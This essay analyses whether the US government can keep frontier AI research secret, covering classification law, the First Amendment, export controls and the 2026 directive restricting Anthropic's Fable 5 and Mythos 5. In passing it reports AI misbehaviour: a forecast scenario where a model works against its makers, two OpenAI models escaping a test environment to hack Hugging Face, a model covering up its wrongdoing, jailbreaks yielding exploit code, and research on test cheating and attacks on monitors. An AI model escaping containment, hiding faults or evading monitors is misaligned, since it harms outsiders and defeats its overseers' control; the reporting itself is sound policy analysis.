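Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research and keeps its best models to itself. China steals one anyway, and the US government tightens security. The American public learns only through a leaked memo that the newest model may be working against its makers. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company keeps going and humanity loses control of AI, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

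In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo set out the argument behind the story. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months after first having a new capability before announcing it. He expected the delay to grow once AI could do most of a company's research, because executives would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. He thought they would bring in the White House, partly for help with security. But each additional outside expert could leak information, so he expected that only a few dozen people would decide whether the models were safe.

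Kokotajlo does not think that is enough people. Some faults in an AI system are easy to correct once they appear, but others lead the system to hide them or resist correction. If the system is more capable than its overseers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He compares the decisions to a moment in the Manhattan Project when physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. He expects an AGI project to face similar questions with "fewer calculations and more speculation", since nobody has laws of AI behaviour to calculate with.

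He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of the models and their safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their models are safe enough. The range is so wide that the estimate amounts to a guess, but outsiders have found faults that companies missed, as David Rein of METR did at Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy gives more time for safety work. If the United States is a year or two ahead, it can take six months to study a worrying model. If China has stolen everything and is a month behind, nobody will dare to pause. This argument is good if the lead is real and the people in charge choose to use it for safety, though Aschenbrenner himself was not confident that a government project would make such decisions competently. Extra time also doesn't help much if everyone with access to the research overlooks the same problems.

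Another reply is to build checks into the secret project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks would not be the only ones measuring them. This would help, but the board would still be small, and people outside the project could not tell whether it was doing its job.

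Kokotajlo wants to keep model weights secure but open up much of the rest. He would let the public know what the latest models can do, let outside scientists study them under supervision, and have companies publish their safety cases. He once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out about American progress even if the American public did not.

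He accepts that his plan would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He thinks most of what companies published would either already be known to Chinese intelligence or be of no use in going faster. That is plausible for a list of a model's capabilities, but less certain for a full safety case, which may have to explain how the company trained the model. Anthropic redacted METR's October 2026 assessment for fear of helping competitors.

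### Who controls the secret

Secrecy also concentrates power. Kokotajlo argues that if a handful of executives and officials had the only superhuman AI, they could use it to take over the government. He thinks decent people are more likely to give in to smaller temptations. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear prosecution if they gave up control, and might ask the AI how to avoid it. He would not rely on a whistleblower to prevent this, because a President who had joined the project at the start would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

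Aschenbrenner also worries about concentrated power, and sees it as a reason for a government project. Without one, he says in Situational Awareness, a private chief executive might control something stronger than the country's military. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while the special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

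He has a point about the companies, but his argument supports public control more than secrecy, because courts and legislators can restrain only what they know about. Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, and that Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did. Harris and Harris, who take a national project seriously, admit that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". They want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence alone, but that chain of command governs a weapon whose existence and purpose are public knowledge.

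### What rivals already know

Much of the knowledge that a government might classify is already public. Aschenbrenner concedes that until about 2022 companies published nearly everything, including the basic design of today's language models and the rules for how they improve with size. His case for secrecy depended on the next set of ideas, such as better uses of reinforcement learning, which companies had stopped sharing. In January 2025, seven months after his essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason.

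OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek got there partly by distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another. If so, a secrecy rule that covers only papers and weights would leave a gap. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that researchers have also recovered whole chunks of one of OpenAI's models by sending it questions. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told the magazine that nobody can reliably prevent users from extracting the secrets of a model that is put online. A government therefore probably could not let companies sell a model while keeping everything about it secret.

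Nuclear secrecy probably slowed some countries, since most had no spies like those who obtained the American bomb design in detail for the Soviet Union. Horowitz therefore goes too far in taking the nuclear case as proof that secrecy does nothing. Similarly, AI secrecy rules that failed against Chinese intelligence might still keep a technique from a criminal group for a few years, which matters more to MIRI's aim than to Aschenbrenner's.

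The worst outcome would be to make AI research secret without securing it against theft. Situational Awareness quotes Andreessen as saying he assumes China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If he is even partly right, classifying the research now would hide it from American academics, outside testers and voters, who obey the law, but not from China. Companies still need much stronger security. RAND defines five security levels, with the fifth needed against a top-priority effort by a state like China. In 2025, Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second.

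Reaching the fifth level would mean losing researchers. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might never be able to give many of them security clearances. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would go and work for a start-up. Aschenbrenner argues that a 10 per cent slowdown is worth accepting if the alternative is that rivals steal everything. But losing a large share of the best researchers would slow the work by far more than 10 per cent, and some of them might take what they know to China.

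Nevo thinks such fears exaggerate what the highest level of security requires. Most work at an AI company does not need direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so only small groups would have to work in isolation. Everyone else could work much as before, and perhaps even publish. But such narrow restrictions would mainly protect the weights. They would protect the methods less, because many more people know them and can take them to their next job.

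## 2025: Could the US government lawfully classify private AI research?

The US government probably cannot classify private AI research in general under current law. It can control some of it, such as work a company does under a government contract and perhaps weapons information that a model produces. For anything broader, it would need a new law from Congress, and even then it would struggle to stop researchers from publishing.

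### No agency has the power now

Executive Order 13526 applies only to information under government control, which already includes some of AI companies' work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials could classify sensitive results that Anthropic produces for the government under such an agreement, but a training method it develops with its own money seems to fall outside the order.

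Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt, both favour restricting dangerous AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call classifying research a sound policy, but they looked for other sources of authority and found none strong enough. They conclude that Congress would first have to authorise classification explicitly.

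The argument relies on two recent Supreme Court decisions. The first, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned a clean-air law that let the Environmental Protection Agency require the "best system of emission reduction" from power plants. The agency had used this law to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled that a change big enough to restructure the energy market needed "clear congressional authorization", and that the law's wording did not provide it. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine. AI would almost certainly count as a major question, since private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024 alone.

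The other decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An agency that newly claimed power over AI research under an old statute would be weak on consistency.

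Of the old statutes, a president would be most likely to try the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones, allocate materials, punish hoarding and require companies to hand over information. President Biden used it as a basis for an executive order on AI safety. Critics called that improper, but nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher think the Act might let the government require cloud companies to report large training runs or serve approved customers first. They do not think it could support secrecy, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for the government, not to keep them from everyone else. Model weights are also not a scarce material, since anyone who has them can copy them.

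The Pentagon's one recent threat to use the Act against an AI company fits this reading. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department might use the Act to make the company supply its models without restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted more access to the technology and did not propose to keep it secret.

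Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber benchmark, avoids the problem by asking companies to cooperate voluntarily. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration could not lawfully have done more. The order invokes no statute, and the courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that lacked one. The government may classify the benchmark itself because it writes the test.

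Mark and Scher are probably right that the government would need a new law, but its lawyers could point out that *West Virginia* was about power stations and that judges usually give a president more leeway on national security. A president might also claim a constitutional power to act without Congress. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but it has never ruled on one about AI.

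The paper's argument is confusing where it says that sensitive AI research would probably fall under "national defense information", its term for all classified information. However much research resembles other secrets, it is classified only if someone with authority classifies it, and the paper has just shown that nobody has that authority for private AI research.

They suggest that Congress could take the Atomic Energy Act as a model and put an agency in charge of a new category of secret AI research. The agency would have to write rules faster than the research changed. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open to public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. Approval to collect standard information from companies takes up to 208 days by their count, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt the agency from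 most of these steps. That would make the rules quicker to write, but researchers outside government would lose their chance to object before their subject became secret.

### Training methods and weights under the First Amendment

If Congress passed such a law, researchers could challenge it as a violation of free speech. Their chances would depend partly on what the government tried to suppress. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models. People write these algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, much as Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption program. A company's research might get somewhat weaker protection than a university's.

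Mark and Scher think model weights probably get no First Amendment protection. A large model can have trillions of weights, and nobody discusses them one at a time. Because weights control what a machine does, Mark and Scher compare them to a program's object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in Bernstein's case.

The judges expressed no opinion on object code, and the court later withdrew the ruling. A court could still reasonably treat publishing weights as sharing research, because scientists do learn from them. Some study weights to find out how a model represents ideas or why it misbehaves, and publishing them lets people outside the company do this work.

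Still, courts have often upheld software rules aimed at what the software does. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 decision in Arizona that let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, and more recent decisions on computer files for 3D-printed guns. These cases would help the government restrict weights more than papers, because a paper does nothing until someone reads it and acts on it.

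A ban on publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Under the usual test, from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice Potter Stewart wrote these words in a separate opinion that only one other justice joined, though Mark and Scher attribute them to the Court's unsigned opinion. The unsigned opinion was much shorter and said that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lower courts have nevertheless used Stewart's wording, as Judge Warren did when he blocked publication in *The Progressive*.

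Stewart's test applies when the government tries to stop publication in advance. Mark and Scher point out that labelling a paper as classified does not by itself stop anyone. In the Pentagon Papers case, the restraint began when the government went to court. The government could instead prosecute a researcher after publication. That would not be a prior restraint, so Stewart's test would not apply, but the government would still have to answer a First Amendment defence.

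Mark and Scher give this route little weight because the government seldom prosecutes leakers. A trial can expose more secrets, so officials often prefer administrative penalties, such as dismissal or loss of access to classified material. But these can be used mainly against people who work for the government or hold clearances, and a researcher at a private company may have no clearance to lose. Congress could threaten such researchers with prison, as the Atomic Energy Act does, and many would keep quiet without a court order.

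Mark and Scher think requiring licenses for models would be legally safer than banning papers. Courts can accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards, produces quick decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. The export rules in Bernstein's case lacked the first three. A licensing system that singled out certain subjects would also have to serve a compelling government interest and restrict little more than that interest required.

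National security can be such an interest even when the danger is not immediate. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two foreign organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court let Congress forbid the teaching, even without proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a court might let the government license models to keep terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. They are less sure that a court would allow licensing to prevent people from losing control of AI, because some judges might find that danger too abstract.

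### Would the evidence from 2026 meet the test?

In September 2025, Mark and Scher could find no demonstration of AI causing destruction. A government lawyer would now have more evidence to show a judge.

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. The breach showed that AI models can attack outsiders without being told to, but it is poor evidence for censorship. The harm came from models that OpenAI was running privately, so a ban on publishing research would not have prevented it. A break-in at one company also falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

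The dispute that led to the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic would be even harder to use, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a jailbreak found for Claude Fable 5 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the facts murky. If Anthropic was right, suppressing its model or its research would have prevented very little. According to *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026), the government imposed its controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic spent those weeks addressing the government's concerns, so the danger may have been real, but it is hard to call damage irreparable if a company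 can prevent it in 18 days.

The government would have a much better case for restricting a few specific documents. HSF Kramer mentions reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used computer systems that human researchers had missed for decades. If someone planned to publish working attacks on such flaws before they were fixed, a judge might well forbid publication until the repairs were done, because criminals could use the attacks within hours. A tested recipe for a dangerous virus would be an even clearer case, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be repaired the way a software flaw can.

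The harm from most AI research would be neither direct nor immediate, though it could be enormous. A paper on cheaper training, for example, does harm only if someone uses it to build a powerful model that then escapes control or helps a criminal. Human extinction, MIRI's main fear, would be irreparable, but Mark and Scher admit that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint against a speculative risk, even an existential one. Judge Warren's argument about unequal risks would help the government, but he could rely on a specific statute, and nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do.

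Judges will also look at how officials have behaved. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, President Trump and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions had been taken. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat, and his department kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

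The court accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. It also found that they should have given the company a chance to respond first. Mark and Scher expect courts to excuse the government from such a hearing in an emergency, but the court saw no urgency here. The case concerned retaliation rather than secret research, so it does not settle how a judge would treat a classification order, but it suggests that officials would need to gather detailed evidence before acting. They would also struggle to explain why a paper was too dangerous to publish if they were letting the developer sell the model it described.

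### Nuclear secrets inside a model

The government may not need a new law to restrict what AI models produce about nuclear weapons. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University, argues that the Atomic Energy Act already covers some of it. If a chatbot explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the explanation from public sources. The government made a similar argument about Howard Morland's article in 1979. It could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, or seek an injunction.

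How the law applies depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can filter dangerous answers, so Zhang and Henderson think that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. A developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on a filter, because users can remove it. If people could retrieve weapons information from the weights, then the weights themselves, or at least the ones that hold the information, might have been secret from the moment training put it there, and publishing them could break the law. Separating the secret weights from the harmless ones would probably be very hard, because a model does not store its knowledge of a subject in one place.

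If Mark and Scher are also right that the First Amendment does not protect model weights, an open model capable of designing a bomb would be one of the easiest things in AI for the government to suppress.

A conviction under the Act requires at least "reason to believe" that the information would be used to harm the United States. Judge Warren largely assumed this once he had decided that Morland's article was dangerous. Zhang and Henderson think a court could make the same assumption about an AI developer, especially one that had itself warned of the danger. They quote, for example, Anthropic's October 2024 warning that its models were getting closer to real risks in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Perversely, publishing a frank safety warning would then give prosecutors evidence against a company that could otherwise plead ignorance.

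The argument has several weaknesses. Its main precedent, from the *Progressive* case, is weak, and Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which the government has used the Act against an AI model. The definition of Restricted Data also excludes everything the government has declassified, including much basic bomb physics, so a model that repeated only that material would reveal no secret. And since the Energy Department's leaders must personally approve any finding that private information is Restricted Data, the department would probably contact a developer before any prosecutor did.

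Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act could override state laws. When federal law fully occupies a subject, states may not regulate it, even with rules consistent with federal law. They discuss SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have held developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. The governor vetoed the bill, but Zhang and Henderson think that if it had become law, the Act could have displaced its nuclear provisions, partly because the Act has no savings clause, which would preserve state law.

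That goes too far. Section 274 of the Act preserves the states' power to regulate nuclear activities for purposes other than protection against radiation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* that federal nuclear law did not prevent a state-law award of punitive damages against the operator of a plutonium plant. Neither the section nor the case concerns secret information, over which federal control is probably stronger, but both make it harder to argue that the Act leaves states no room to regulate. California's current law, SB 53, is also less vulnerable to preemption than SB 1047 was, because it lets developers redact whatever federal law forbids them to publish, so they can usually obey both. The Act could displace only the nuclear part of a state's AI law, not its rules on hacking or biological weapons.

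The same limit prevents officials from using the Act against AI research as a whole. An improved training method is not data about nuclear weapons, even if someone could later ask the model about them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach. If ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, it may be better to focus on the later steps towards a weapon. John Aristotle Phillips made a similar point in 1976 when he called for stronger safeguards on plutonium.

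### What export controls can reach

Export controls cover many more subjects than the Atomic Energy Act. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

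Whether that was lawful depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein says weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. Under those rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them, but could shut foreign researchers out of their own company's work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter to Anthropic required a licence for its foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this requirement could, in the short term, keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

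Some of a model's answers might also qualify as technology, which the rules define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build controlled hacking tools could be an example. But the letter named the two models, not particular answers.

The least certain theory is that a foreigner who merely uses a model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objections. Users see only the model's replies. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The department could reasonably answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has complained of foreign laboratories doing. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though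 people can recover source code from it with enough effort. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they clearly covered it already.

The letter was also weak because it restricted foreigners from every country, while one of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. No court has ruled on any of this. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

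Export controls are a much weaker tool against publication. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software once they have been made public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers manuscripts submitted for publication to a journal or an open conference. The government can therefore use these controls to restrict which Anthropic employees see an unpublished training method, but the current rules do not let it stop Anthropic from publishing the method or a system card.

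The exemption offers limited protection. It covers only unclassified information, so it would not help an author if Congress created a power to classify AI research. The Commerce Department created the exemption by regulation and has already made exceptions to it for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce gun parts. It could try to add AI training methods to those exceptions, but would face the same free-speech arguments that Bernstein made. A separate law on economic emergencies, which presidents use for sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, that law would have been an even weaker basis for the directive.

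The department once had a specific control on weights, a January 2025 rule that created an export category for the weights of some advanced models but left out published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department as saying that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room for the department to change its position. The government never enforced the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms. It formally removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

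Even without a listed category, the department can send letters to individual companies and does not have to publish them. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg printed it four days later.

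## April to June 2026: The first US restrictions on frontier models

The first limit on a frontier model in 2026 came from its developer, Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the general public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. By the end of June the US government had ordered a classified test for models of this kind, reportedly told its own testers to stop publishing, barred foreigners from two newer Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

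### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February. The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Later tests showed how good the model was at hacking, and Anthropic decided to offer it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access.

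In the model's system card, Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The card was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available. It is more than 240 pages long and covers trials of how much the model helps people with virology, tests of its ability to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, and cases in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

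Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for risks involving hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. On 13 April Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities, giving readers at least one account not written by Anthropic. Anthropic redacted parts of a companion report on alignment risk. It explained in the report that its technical staff could read the redacted passages and that it planned to show them to some outside reviewers.

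Anthropic therefore published most of its test results but restricted access to the model, whose weights it would have kept private anyway. The public mainly lost the chance to check the results, because researchers outside the programme could not run the model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites "new national security considerations" from advanced AI and includes a promise not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Much of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a voluntary framework for using it.

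The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. It is unclear from the wording whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it.

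The government already kept its tests of AI models' nuclear capabilities secret, and the order extended classified testing to hacking. The order does not require officials to classify the threshold or the results, but both come from a classified government process, so officials could easily classify them. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", without specifying who decides what is appropriate. It does not restrict what developers publish about their own tests, models or research methods.

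Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Gizmodo reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days. The 30-day period in the order ends when the model is released to partners, though news reports often described it as a period before wider release. If the partners then have exclusive access for some weeks, the public waits longer than 30 days.

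The government's access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These seem meant mainly to keep officials from leaking a company's secrets. But the order does not set out the terms, and an agreement could also bar the company from revealing what the officials found.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This prevents agencies from using section 3 as a source of that power, but it doesn't ban licensing, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on other laws to require a licence.

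The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weaknesses in the order. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and a voluntary scheme will miss risks if major developers stay out or the review is too short. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about many models could also attract attackers.

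### CAISI stops reporting, then resumes with Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, was losing influence before Executive Order 14409. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported. Later that month the department removed their details from its website without explanation. The order then put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the work on frontier models. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives the unit's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only a consulting role.

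On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal published Amrith Ramkumar's story about the pause in CAISI's public reports. Gizmodo's summary names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would apparently continue testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal's unnamed sources also described a dispute inside the administration, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

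The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The White House did not confirm that reason on the record, and its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the newspaper only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. In August, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) was still asking the Commerce Department for its "specific justifications". Concern about misuse is a poor reason to withhold a score or a general finding about a model's safeguards.

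The objections came from both parties. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the Republican senator supported giving the NSA a role in testing but asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help later researchers and the companies and groups that build tests. Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with them, which is plausible but goes further than the text.

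The halt affected test results, but it is hard to say how many reports the public lost, because CAISI had published little about American models before June. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes evaluations of several DeepSeek models and, in April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, all of which are Chinese. It also includes a pre-release model test that CAISI ran jointly with its British counterpart when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service says that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

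CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks of the Journal's report. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber attacks. Later in July CAISI and the AI Security Institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models.

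NIST lists no CAISI report since June devoted to an American model, and the new reports include American models only for comparison. This selection suits a government that wants to show that the United States is ahead, but it does little to help the public judge the models that most Americans use. Britain's institute, UK AISI, was freer, and in July it published work on cheating by frontier models during tests and on attacks against the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally.

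### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day the Journal's story appeared. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards.

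At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and it applied "until further notice". According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions.

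Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had shared only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

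On 30 June, Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the letter contained no government evidence to weigh against it.

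The directive restricted use of the model but did not order Anthropic to withdraw any document about it. Officials did not publish the letter or give Anthropic written details of the danger. Harvard Law Review criticised the government for withdrawing a technology worldwide through "a secret letter issued without warning". A public finding would have let Anthropic respond and others judge the dispute, but Anthropic at first had to guess what danger officials had in mind.

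#### Foreign staff and foreign testers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access along with everyone else. On 26 June Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some users and wrote again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, the terms were therefore easier for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

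The first letter did not exempt foreign evaluators. The restrictions applied to testers at Britain's AI Security Institute as they did to other foreign users, and an American evaluator would have needed licences for its foreign staff. None of the accounts describes a test that the directive interrupted, and the British institute had finished its work for the system card before the release. The harm to evaluation was probably small because the controls lasted only 18 days. Longer controls would have stopped foreign testers from following up on problems that appeared after release.

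The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and international partners. Foreign organisations could therefore still be waiting on informal talks after the legal restriction ended.

In September, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's institute for testing before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such exclusions as Washington came to treat its lead in AI as a security asset. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove that the US government asked for the exclusion.

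#### What Anthropic offered

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This was a government test of an American model, but the company that benefited from the result published it in one sentence, three weeks after the reported halt, so readers could not see what CAISI had tried or where the safeguards had failed.

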